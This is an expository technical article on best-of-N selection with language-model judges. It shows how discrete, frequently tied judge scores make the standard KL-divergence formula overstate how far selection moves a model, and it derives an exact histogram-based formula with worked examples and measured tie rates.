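# How discrete and tied judge scores change the true cost of best-of-N selection

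## Best-of-N selection and the formula for its divergence

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N answers to a prompt, a second system scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Some authors call it rejection sampling or reranking. Because it needs only samples from the model, it also works when the model's weights are not accessible. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for this setting.

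The *reference policy* is the original model's probability distribution over responses to one prompt, and the N candidates are independent draws from it. The *judge* scores the candidates. It can be a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a general language model instructed to give a score from, say, 1 to 10. The *best-of-N policy* is the distribution of the selected response.

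Suppose someone asks a model what to cook tonight. The model suggests soup 50% of the time, pasta 30% and curry 20%, and the judge gives these dishes 1, 2 and 3 points. With N = 2, best-of-N returns soup only if both draws are soup, which happens 25% of the time. It returns curry if at least one draw is curry, which happens 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the time. It returns pasta the remaining 39% of the time. Selection therefore changes the distribution of suggestions without changing the model.

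The usual measure of how different it is is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the best-of-N policy from the reference policy. For each response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over responses as the new policy produces them:

divergence = E[log(π_N(y) / π_ref(y))], with y drawn from π_N

Here π_N is the best-of-N policy and π_ref is the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give it in nats. For the dinners, the divergence is 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) + 0.39 log(0.39/0.3) + 0.36 log(0.36/0.2), or about 0.141 nats.

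### Why divergence counts as a cost

Developers usually know the reference policy's behaviour fairly well. Selection replaces it with a less familiar distribution, and the divergence limits how unfamiliar that distribution can be. If the reference policy produces some kind of bad output, such as a recipe that would make people ill, with a small probability ε, then any policy at divergence D from it produces that kind of output with probability at most (D + log 2)/log(1/ε). When ε is one in a million and D is 0.636 nats, this bound is about 10%.

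That is a loose guarantee. Best-of-4 selection, which has a divergence of at most 0.636 nats, picks a bad recipe at most four times in a million, far below the 10% ceiling, because the judge can pick one only if it is among the four draws. But the ceiling holds for every policy with that divergence, however developers produced it, and that generality is a large part of the measure's appeal.

KL divergence also matters for more practical reasons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a summarizing model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that included a penalty for KL divergence. They used the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model had seen in training, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025),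 in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, add that a small divergence implies that the new policy largely retains the reference policy's capabilities.

Best-of-N selection can lead to overoptimization. A judge's scores only approximate what people want, so strong selection on them favors responses the judge overrates. Schweisthal and colleagues show this effect on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using three reference models and a reward model as the judge. As N grows, the average score of the selected response keeps rising, while the share of correct answers peaks and then falls.

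Divergence became the standard axis for plotting this kind of curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a large "gold" reward model stands in for the human, and smaller reward models imitate it. When best-of-N selection used one of the smaller models, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls. Any error in the divergence therefore changes the fitted α and β and the location of the peak.

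The same paper concludes that divergence gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N selection for the same gain, and some changes to a policy increase the divergence without changing either score. Even within best-of-N, the trends are only as accurate as the divergence values they are plotted against.

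### Deriving the formula

The divergence figure for best-of-N selection nearly always comes from the formula log N − (N−1)/N. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) gives a short derivation, much like the one below.

We first replace each response's score with its rank u, the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy scores no higher. A response at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the model writes. If scores vary continuously, so that no single score has positive probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1. This follows because u is a percentile, so 30% of responses fall in the bottom 30%, and likewise for every other percentage.

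Now draw N candidates. The highest rank among them lies below u only if all N ranks do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

N·u^(N−1)

Selection treats responses at the same rank equally, so this density is also the factor by which selection multiplies a response's probability. With N = 4, a response at the top becomes four times as likely as before, and one at the median becomes half as likely. The probability is unchanged at about u = 0.63.

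The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, taken over winners:

E[log(N·u^(N−1))] = log N + (N−1)·E[log u]

What remains is the average of log u when u has density N·u^(N−1). Integration by parts gives −1/N. Substituting it yields the continuous-score formula:

divergence = log N − (N−1)/N

The first term, log N, is the divergence of a policy that keeps only responses from the top 1/N of the reference distribution and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Best-of-N selection is less strict. With 16 candidates, there is a 36% chance that none falls in the top sixteenth, in which case the winner comes from further down. The second term, which approaches 1 as N grows, is subtracted to account for this.

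| N | log N | (N−1)/N | Divergence by the formula (nats) | Average rank of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.750 | 0.636 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 2.773 | 0.938 | 1.835 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 4.159 | 0.984 | 3.175 | 0.985 |

Once N is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, so large divergences are expensive to reach. Ten nats takes about 60,000 candidates.

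The formula depends only on N, not on the prompt, the model or the judge, so a researcher can fill in the horizontal axis of a plot without computing any response probabilities. That independence from the judge is also some reason to doubt the formula. If a judge gives every response the same score and the winner is picked at random, selection leaves the reference policy unchanged and the true divergence is zero. The formula still gives 3.175 nats for N = 64.

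The first step of the derivation fails when scores are discrete, because the rank u is uniform only if no single score has positive probability. If a judge gives 7 out of 10 to a third of all responses, all of those responses share one value of u. The second step also fails, because several candidates may tie for the highest score, and the density N·u^(N−1) does not cover ties. In the dinner example, both draws are the same dish in 38% of pairs, and the true divergence is 0.141 nats, while the formula gives 0.193.

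### How the formula became standard

Gao and colleagues credit the formula to an appendix of the 2020 summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues, which used it to compare how far best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning depart from the starting model. At equal average reward, the model trained by reinforcement learning had moved farther.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a model that answers questions by browsing the web. Their best version used best-of-N selection, also called rejection sampling, to choose the answer that a reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Selecting from 64 candidates per question also outperformed the team's reinforcement-learning model.

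*Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI blog post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, describes the KL divergence as measuring "how much optimization we have done". It gives the formula and says it is exact if there are "no point masses", that is, no single values with positive probability. Later that year, Gao and colleagues used the formula when they fitted their curve on selection with up to 1,000 candidates, about 6 nats. The curve also held when they tested it at 60,000 candidates.

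Later papers often omitted this condition. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, lists several that treat the formula as an equality and shows what equality requires: different responses must get different scores, there must be infinitely many possible responses, and the distribution of scores must be continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit fails the second requirement. Beirami and colleagues, who proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound, say that Hilton and Gao left the needed assumption implicit. That seems a little harsh on Hilton and Gao, whose post mentions point masses, but it is fair to much of the later work.

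Assuming that distinct responses have distinct scores did little harm at first. A reward model of the kind Stiennon and colleagues trained outputs a real number, so two different summaries will hardly ever get exactly the same score. Almost all ties then occur because the model writing the summaries produces the same text twice, which is rare for long answers. But a judge that gives whole numbers can give a 7 to two responses with no sentence in common. How often this happens has to be measured. Schweisthal and colleagues name a language-model judge as one possible scorer, but the proposition behind their estimator still requires distinct responses to have distinct scores.

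### Two outputs, two scores

The smallest example of the formula failing comes from Beirami and colleagues. A model has two possible outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability one half, and the score of each output is the output itself. Best-of-N selection returns 0 only when all N draws are 0, which has probability 1/2^N. Otherwise it returns 1. Putting these two probabilities into the definition of the divergence gives

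divergence = log 2 − h(1/2^N)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no event of probability p is. As N grows, the output becomes nearly certain, h shrinks to zero, and the divergence settles at log 2, or 0.693 nats. It never goes higher.

| N | Chance of returning 1 | True divergence (nats) | Continuous-score formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
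| 2 | 0.750 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.99998 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 64 | nearly 1 | 0.693 | 3.175 |

For a policy with two equally likely outputs, the formula overstates the divergence by 0.06 nats when there are two candidates, which few people would notice on a plot. With 16 candidates, it gives more than two and a half times the true value. Selection then already returns the better output in all but one of 65,536 cases, so increasing to 60,000 candidates would barely change the policy, even though it would take 3,750 times as much computation and raise the formula's value to 10 nats.

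The number of outputs matters less than the number of distinct scores, so the result in the two-output example can also hold for a model with many outputs. If a judge passes half of a model's essays and fails the other half, and the selection chooses at random among tied candidates, the divergence is the same as in the table, even if the model never writes the same essay twice.

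## How often language-model judges give tied scores

The error in the continuous-score formula comes from ties, so its size depends on how often judges give tied scores. The judge that passes half of all essays ties on half of all pairs. In one large test of best-of-N selection, GPT-5 tied on two-thirds of pairs even though it used a 0–100 scale, which allows far fewer ties.

### Repeated responses, tied pairs and top ties

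If a model writes the same response twice, a deterministic judge gives both copies the same score, but a judge that samples its answer may score them differently. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when judges rated each response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most common one.

A judge can also give the same score to two different responses, which is the usual source of ties when scores are whole numbers. The *pairwise tie rate* covers both cases. It is the chance that two independent responses to one prompt get the same score. If a response gets score level k with probability p_k, two responses both get it with probability p_k², so

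pairwise tie rate = Σ_k p_k²

Best-of-N selection depends only on the candidates with the highest score. A *top tie* occurs when two or more candidates share that score. If a judge scores four recipes 8, 5, 5 and 5, three of the six pairs tie, but there is no top tie because only one recipe scored 8. If the scores are 8, 8, 5 and 3, only one pair ties, and it is a top tie.

To find the probability of a top tie, first find the probability of a sole winner. A given candidate wins alone at level k if it gets k and the other N−1 candidates all score lower. The chance that one response scores lower than k is F_{k−1}. Any of the N candidates can be the winner, so

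top-tie rate = 1 − N·Σ_k p_k·F_{k−1}^(N−1)

With two candidates, this equals the pairwise tie rate. With more, the two rates can be far apart. (Probability theorists study the same question in general form: *Approximations for the number of maxima and near-maxima in independent data* (2025) gives error bounds for approximating how many observations equal the maximum.)

### Measured tie rates

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. Each prompt has four candidate responses. Two come from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response separately, using a single whole number from 0 to 100 to cover helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness.

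GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of response pairs tied. In a subsample of 500 prompts, 99% had at least two responses tied for the highest score, so the selection nearly always depended partly on chance. The dataset's quality labels tied on only 16.1% of pairs, which suggests that most of the tied responses were not equally good.

Repeated responses can explain only a small part of this tie rate. Even if the two responses from the identically instructed model always tied, the other five pairs on each prompt would still have to tie about 60% of the time for the average to reach 66.5%.

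A third of the pairs had different scores, but hardly any prompt had a single top-scoring candidate. The differences must therefore come mostly from weaker candidates that scored below a tied top score. GPT-5 still did better than chance by ruling out those candidates, and its selections achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would achieve over a random choice.

Landesberg also ran five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, and ran one of those judges on a small set of fresh responses from a single model.

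| Judge | Prompts | Source of candidates | Pairwise tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5,000 | Several policies | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 500 | Several policies | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 500 | Several policies | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 500 | Several policies | 57.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 500 | Several policies | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 500 | Several policies | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 24 | One policy, fresh draws | 69.4% |

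GPT-5.2's result shows that a language-model judge can avoid frequent ties. GPT-5.2 was also the best selector of the five judges, capturing 69.4% of the possible improvement. But tie rate alone is a poor indicator of a judge's quality. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B tied about equally often but captured 47.7% and 18.6% of the possible improvement, respectively.

The 24-prompt pilot most closely matches the usual definition of best-of-N selection because all four candidates for each prompt are sampled from one reference policy. GPT-4.1-mini tied on 100 of the pilot's 144 pairs (69.4%), compared with 57.8% of pairs when the candidates came from several policies. A higher rate is to be expected because responses from one model tend to resemble each other, but 24 prompts are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

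The tie rate also depends on the task. In Landesberg's tests on other datasets, the pairwise tie rate was 37.0% for answers to math problems, 31.7% on HelpSteer2 (a collection of rated assistant responses), and 19.4% on RewardBench2 (a benchmark for reward models).

Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, found many ties in a quite different task, judging research proposals. Among evaluators that score one proposal at a time, language models that had to give whole-number ratings often had exact-tie rates above 40–60%. The team's own reward models, which output decimals, tied on at most 1.14% of comparisons. Some of the pairs compared were an accepted and a rejected conference submission whose average scores from human reviewers differed by at least half a point.

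### Few values or crowded values

Using only 20 score values does not by itself explain GPT-5's ties, although Landesberg argues that it makes top ties nearly universal among four candidates. If a judge uses K values equally often, the pairwise tie rate is 1/K, and the top-tie rate for four candidates is 1 − (1 − 1/K)². With K = 20, these rates are 5% and about 10%, far below 66.5% and 99%.

Ties become common when most scores fall on one or two values. The table shows the tie rates for four simple distributions.

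| How the judge spreads its scores | Pairwise tie rate | Top ties, N = 4 | Top ties, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty values, used equally | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| Twenty values, 80% of scores on the highest, the rest spread evenly | 64% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Two values, 80% of scores on the higher | 68% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Two values, 80% of scores on the lower | 68% | 59% | 89% |

If 80% of responses get the highest score, ties occur about as often whether the judge uses two values or twenty. The frequency of ties for the top score depends more on whether the most common score is also the highest. With two values, moving the 80% from the higher value to the lower leaves the pairwise tie rate at 68% but cuts the rate of ties for the top score at N = 4 from 97% to 59%.

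The two-value judge with 80% of its scores on the higher value comes close to GPT-5's measured rates. The comparison is only illustrative, because the candidates in that test came from different policies and each prompt has its own score distribution. Still, it shows that having most scores fall on the top value is enough to produce such rates, while having 20 possible values is not.

The number of distinct scores a judge uses matters more when there are many candidates. If a judge uses 20 scores equally often, the chance of a tie for first place rises from 10% at N = 4 to 87% at N = 64, because several of the 64 candidates are likely to get the highest of the 20 scores.

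*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) divides 1 by the tie rate to get the number of equally used score levels that would produce the same rate. This is a better measure than a count of values. GPT-5's tie rate of 66.5% corresponds to about one and a half levels.

### Which numbers judges favor

Gondara and colleagues had three language models score the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in several formats. On a 0–100 scale, the judges used 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores. Multiples of five made up 74.7% of scores from Nemotron, 95.9% from Qwen and 99.6% from DeepSeek. DeepSeek gave 70.2% of responses a score of 85, 75, 65 or 45.

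The number of distinct scores also depends on how many responses the judge has scored. In random samples of a third of the responses, DeepSeek's number of distinct scores fell from 37 to about 28, while its effective number of levels stayed at 7.0.

| Format | Tie rate across all responses | Effective levels | Prompts with a top tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
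| 1–5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0–100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The tie rates in this table compare responses across all prompts, so they tend to understate how often two answers to the same prompt tie. A judge may give 85 to most answers to an easy question and 45 to most answers to a hard one. If the scores on each prompt were spread evenly over seven to ten levels, at least two of four candidates would tie for the highest score 19–27% of the time. The measured rate is about twice that, with slightly fewer than four candidates per prompt.

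The same paper concludes that the format determines the tie rate almost independently of the judge. In its data, the format accounts for 97% of the variation in tie rates and the judge for 0.4%. The paper acknowledges that part of the format's effect is unavoidable, because a judge that can only accept or reject must tie on at least half of all pairs. However, tie rates ranged from 24.8% to 60.7% among Landesberg's five judges, which is good reason to think that the judge matters too.

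Ties are also frequent on short scales when people prefer one of the two responses. *Reference-Free Rating* reports how often a judge scores the preferred response strictly higher than the other, and how often it scores it at least as high. For Llama 70B on a 1–5 scale, these figures are 50.1% and 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs are tied. For the smaller InternLM2.5 20B, 69.0% are tied. On a 1–10 scale, preferred responses often scored above 8, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower.

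Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) found in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* that human reviewers at a large machine-learning conference, who rated papers from 1 to 5, also gave a significant fraction of tied scores. The scoring guide reserved a 3 or higher for the top 30% of papers and a 4 or higher for the top 3%. If reviewers had followed it exactly, at least 32% of random pairs of papers would have tied, mostly among weaker papers. Language-model judges tend to give scores clustered near the top of the scale instead, which is worse for best-of-N selection.

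Changing the ends of the scale changes which scores a judge gives most often. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini rate 2,284 responses from six benchmarks on several scales. On a 0–5 scale, 78.9% of responses got a 5, so at least 62% of random pairs tie. On a 6.2–7.2 scale, the most common score was 7.0, given to 58.5% of responses. On a 3.7–4.7 scale, it was 4.6, given to only 32.9%.

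An unusual scoring range makes the scores less consistent, even if it reduces ties. After conversion to a common scale, 81.5% of ratings on the 6.2–7.2 range differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from the same judge's ratings on a 0–100 scale.

Developers can also have good reasons to choose a short scale, since a longer one does not necessarily give better scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales on six benchmarks and found that language models agreed with people most closely on a 0–5 scale and least closely on a 0–10 scale.

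Some instructions that make a judge more consistent also increase ties. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent response. On a set of math problems scored from 6.2 to 7.2, this instruction reduced the share of ratings that were more than 10 points away from the 0–5 ratings, from 64.8% to 3.2%. But 95.4% of the answers then got the maximum, compared with 72.4% when the prompt only listed the allowed scores. At that rate, at least 91% of random pairs of answers tie.

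## The exact divergence when ties are broken at random

Ties make the continuous-score formula wrong, but they also make the true divergence easy to calculate. If ties for the highest score are broken at random, the divergence depends only on N and on how often the judge gives each score. Suppose a judge gives 3 points to 10% of responses to a prompt, 4 points to 30% and 5 points to 60%. Those percentages are enough to calculate the exact divergence for any N.

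### The score of the winner

As with ranks in the continuous case, the winner scores k or less only if all N candidates do, which has probability F_k^N. Subtracting the probability that the winner scores below k leaves the probability that it scores exactly k:

q_k = F_k^N − F_{k−1}^N

With four candidates and the judge just described, the winner scores 4 or less with probability 0.4^4, or 2.6%. It scores 5 the other 97.4% of the time, up from 60% for a single response.

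Beirami and colleagues prove the same expression for the probability of an individual response, assuming that no two responses have the same score. The expression for score levels does not need this assumption. It also holds under any tie-breaking rule, because tied candidates have the same score whichever one wins.

### Why tied responses share one factor

The divergence depends on how selection changes the probability of each response. Selection changes the probability of level k from p_k to q_k, so on average it multiplies the probability of a response at that level by q_k/p_k. With random tie-breaking, this factor is exact for every response at the level.

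To see why, suppose four candidates score 5, 5, 4 and 3. Each of the two 5-point candidates is a random draw from the model's 5-point responses. A coin toss between them produces another such draw, because the coin ignores everything about the responses except their scores. A response that makes up 2% of the model's 5-point responses therefore also makes up 2% of the 5-point winners. (A rule that prefers the longer of two tied responses would break this argument.)

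Choi and colleagues reach the same result by counting. Take one candidate with score k and call the other N−1 candidates its rivals. It can win only if no rival scores higher. The probability that exactly j rivals also score k, while the rest score lower, is

C(N−1, j)·p_k^j·F_{k−1}^(N−1−j)

where C(N−1, j) is the number of ways to choose the j tied rivals. The candidate then shares first place with j others and wins with probability 1/(j+1). Adding up over j gives its chance of winning:

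Σ_j C(N−1, j)·p_k^j·F_{k−1}^(N−1−j)/(j+1) = (F_k^N − F_{k−1}^N)/(N·p_k)

Since C(N−1, j)/(j+1) equals C(N, j+1)/N, the sum is 1/(N·p_k) times the binomial expansion of (F_{k−1} + p_k)^N without its first term, F_{k−1}^N.

A given response can turn up in any of the N positions, so its total chance of being the winner is N times its original probability times the chance above. The factor is therefore

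q_k/p_k = (F_k^N − F_{k−1}^N)/(F_k − F_{k−1})

With two candidates, this is F_k + F_{k−1}. For a response that scores 5 in the example, it equals 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so selection raises the probability of a 5 from 60% to 84%.

Schweisthal and colleagues count tied rivals the same way in their proof. The proof never uses their condition that distinct responses have distinct scores, so it also holds for whole-number scores.

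The continuous case is the limit as p_k shrinks to zero. F_{k−1} then approaches F_k, and the fraction above becomes the derivative of F^N with respect to F. This derivative, N·F^(N−1), is the density used to derive the continuous-score formula.

Another way of writing the factor shows where ties enter. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train a model to imitate best-of-N selection so that it needs only one sample per prompt. They split the factor into two parts:

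q_k/p_k = F_k^(N−1) × [1 + r + r² + … + r^(N−1)], where r = F_{k−1}/F_k

The first part is the chance that no rival scores higher. The second part, which Sessa and colleagues attribute to collisions between candidates, lies between 1 and N. With continuous scores, r is 1 and the second part is N. When a large share of responses has score level k, r is well below 1 and the second part can be far smaller. Sessa and colleagues assume a strict order among responses, but the same product holds for score levels when ties are broken at random. In the example with N = 4, the probability of a 5-point response is multiplied by 1.6, while under continuous scores the probability of the best responses is multiplied by 4.

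### The histogram formula

Every response at level k has the same factor, so the logarithm in the definition of the divergence is log(q_k/p_k) for all of them. The winner lands on level k with probability q_k. Averaging over levels gives

divergence = Σ_k q_k·log(q_k/p_k)

The right-hand side is also the *score-level divergence*, the KL divergence between the winner's score distribution and the reference policy's. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between the two policies over responses is the score-level divergence plus the average divergence within each score level. Random tie-breaking leaves the distribution within each level unchanged, so the second term is zero and the two divergences are equal. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the chain rule to establish the same equality for a different policy, which multiplies each response's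 probability by an exponential function of its score.

The argument requires the judge to always give the same response the same score, since otherwise a response has no single level. For such a judge, a histogram of its scores on the prompt completely determines the divergence.

The histogram formula is much more practical than the definition of the divergence, which involves the probability of each complete response under both policies. Companies that sell access to a model often return only text, so those probabilities may be unavailable. The formula also doesn't depend on how many different responses the model can write or what the score levels are called. If a judge uses only the scores 0, 50 and 100, with masses 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the divergence is the same as for scores of 3, 4 and 5 with those masses.

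### Two histograms worked through

The first example is a judge that uses five score levels and rarely gives the highest. On one prompt, responses score 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05. The calculation below uses four candidates.

| Score | p_k | F_k | q_k | Factor q_k/p_k | q_k·log(q_k/p_k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.000006 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |
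| 7 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.0016 | 0.011 | −0.0072 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.1769 | 0.393 | −0.1652 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.6360 | 2.120 | 0.4779 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.1855 | 3.710 | 0.2432 |

The last column adds up to 0.549 nats, while the continuous-score formula gives 0.636. Most winners score 9, because four draws usually include a 9 but rarely a 10.

With 16 candidates, the winner scores 10 in 56.0% of cases, 9 in 43.9% and 8 in 0.1%. These scores contribute 1.3525, 0.1673 and −0.0062 nats to the divergence, for a total of 1.514 nats. With 64 candidates, the winner scores 10 in 96.2% of cases and 9 in the rest, and the contributions of 2.8465 and −0.0780 nats add up to 2.769 nats. With 256 candidates, the winner scores less than 10 about twice in a million selections, and the divergence is 2.996 nats.

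The effect of selection on scores in the middle of the scale changes as N grows. Compared with a single draw, a response that scores 9 is 2.1 times as likely with four candidates, 1.5 times as likely with 16, and only an eighth as likely with 64. Selection favors 9s while 10s are hard to find, but a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a 10, which is chosen instead.

The second histogram, with scores of 3, 4 and 5, resembles the output of the judges that give most responses the top score. With four candidates, the calculation is short.

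| Score | p_k | F_k | q_k | Factor q_k/p_k | q_k·log(q_k/p_k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | −0.0007 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0255 | 0.085 | −0.0629 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9744 | 1.624 | 0.4725 |

The total is 0.409 nats. With 16 candidates, the winner scores 5 in all but about four of every ten million selections, and the divergence is 0.511 nats. For any larger N, the divergence is the same to three decimal places.

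| N | Scores 6–10 (nats) | Scores 3–5 (nats) | Continuous-score formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.156 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.409 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 1.514 | 0.511 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 2.769 | 0.511 | 3.175 |
| 256 | 2.996 | 0.511 | 4.549 |

The formula is a tolerable approximation for the five-level judge up to N = 64, where it is 15% too high. For the three-level judge, it is already 56% too high at N = 4 and more than six times too high at N = 64. Selecting from 64 candidates with the three-level judge changes the policy less than the formula predicts for selecting from four.

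### The limit for large N

As N grows, F_k^N goes to zero for every level below the highest, so the winner almost always has the highest score reachable on that prompt. The probability of that score rises from p_top to 1, which means that its factor approaches 1/p_top. The terms for all the other levels vanish, leaving

divergence → −log p_top

For the two histograms, the limits are −log 0.05 = 2.996 and −log 0.6 = 0.511 nats. They depend only on the top-score mass. A judge that uses twenty scores equally often also has a top-score mass of 0.05, so it has the same limit as the five-level judge.

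Choi and colleagues give the same limit for a fixed pool of m equally likely responses. If n_top of them tie for the highest score, the divergence cannot exceed log(m/n_top). They remark that the divergence therefore stays small even for moderate N when many responses tie for the top score.

The limit on the divergence can be very low when a judge often gives the top score. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score 78.9% of the time on a 0–5 scale. If the top-score mass on a prompt equals that share, the divergence cannot exceed 0.24 nats, little more than the formula's value for two candidates. At 95.4%, the highest share in their math tests, the limit is 0.05 nats.

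In the limit, the selected response is a random draw from those that get the highest score. A more direct way to get such a draw is to generate responses one at a time and stop at the first with that score. Beirami and colleagues analyze this method, called rewind-and-repeat, for any threshold score. If a response reaches the threshold with probability w, the method takes 1/w draws on average and its divergence is log(1/w). With the five-level judge and a threshold of 10, that means 20 draws on average and 2.996 nats. Best-of-64 selection uses more than three times as many draws and still returns a 9 in 3.8% of cases. But rewind-and-repeat requires knowing which score is reachable, because with a threshold of 10 it would never stop on a prompt where no response can earn a 10.

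When the top score is very rare, the divergence can level off well below its limit before rising again. Beirami and colleagues plot an example with five possible outputs, in which the best has a probability of one in ten thousand and the others are equally likely. The histogram formula gives 1.33 nats at N = 16 and 1.41 at N = 100, close to the limit of log 4, or 1.39 nats, that would apply without the best output. Once N is large enough that the samples are likely to include the best output, the divergence climbs again, to 5.67 nats at N = 10,000 and eventually to 9.21. A judge that gives a 10 to one response in ten thousand would produce the same kind of plateau.

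### Pass/fail checkers

The simplest judge has two levels. A program that runs a model's code against a set of tests, for example, may report only whether the code passed. If a single response passes with probability p, all N candidates fail with probability (1−p)^N, and the histogram formula becomes

divergence = [1 − (1−p)^N]·log([1 − (1−p)^N]/p) + (1−p)^N·(N−1)·log(1−p)

The first term covers selections in which at least one candidate passes, and the second covers those in which every candidate fails, so the winner is a random failure. When p = 1/2, the expression reduces to log 2 − h(1/2^N), as in the example with two equally likely outputs.

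| Chance that a response passes | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.459 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 0.217 | 1.416 | 2.291 | 2.303 |
| 1% | 0.025 | 0.272 | 1.498 | 4.605 |
| Continuous-score formula | 0.636 | 1.835 | 3.175 | none |

At N = 4, the divergence is small for both the easiest and the hardest tests. When 90% of responses pass, selection can change little because most responses already pass. When only 1% pass, selection could change a lot, but all four candidates fail 96% of the time, and the user then gets a random failed response.

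Adding candidates does not change the policy on the easy test, but on the hard test, going from 4 to 64 candidates raises the divergence sixtyfold, much more than the formula predicts. A small divergence at one value of N may therefore not stay small as N increases.

### The expected score and the number of tied winners

The distribution q_k also gives the average score of the winner, which is Σ_k k·q_k. An equivalent sum is often easier to compute. For whole-number scores, start from the lowest score and add the probability that the winner scores above each level in turn:

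expected winning score = lowest score + Σ_k (1 − F_k^N)

where k runs from the lowest score to the one just below the highest. *Order statistics for a discrete parent distribution* (1966), an early systematic study of ranked samples from discrete distributions, obtains averages in this way from the tails of the cumulative distribution.

The top-tie rate is one minus the chance of a unique winner, N·Σ_k p_k·F_{k−1}^(N−1). *Approximations for the number of maxima and near-maxima in independent data* gives a similar sum for the average number of candidates that share the highest score, N·Σ_k p_k·F_k^(N−1). The only difference is that F_k replaces F_{k−1}, which allows other candidates to tie with the winner.

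| N | Expected winner, scores 6–10 | Top-tie rate | Average number sharing first place | Expected winner, scores 3–5 | Top-tie rate | Average number sharing first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15 | – | 1 | 4.50 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 9.01 | 48% | 1.7 | 4.97 | 85% | 2.5 |
| 16 | 9.56 | 62% | 3.0 | 5.00 | over 99.9% | 9.6 |
| 64 | 9.96 | 87% | 4.0 | 5.00 | over 99.9% | 38.4 |
| 256 | 10.00 | over 99.9% | 12.8 | 5.00 | over 99.9% | 153.6 |

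For large N, the average number of candidates sharing first place is close to N·p_top. If about 12.8 of 256 candidates tie for first place and one is chosen at random, the choice is effectively a random draw from the top 1 in 20, which is why the divergence approaches log 20 ≈ 2.996. Doubling N also doubles the number of tied candidates, so the choice is still from the top 1 in 20 and the divergence stops growing.

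With the three-level judge, the expected score rises by only 0.03 points between 4 and 16 candidates and then stops. Extra candidates don't improve the selection after that because this judge can't distinguish between the tied responses. Those responses may differ in quality, so the extra candidates might still be useful with a better judge.

### Ties for first place in probability theory

In *The Asymptotic Probability of a Tie for First Place*, Eisenberg, Stengle and Strang (1993) studied how likely n players with independent whole-number scores are to tie for the highest score as n grows. The same problem arises in best-of-N selection, with candidates in place of players.

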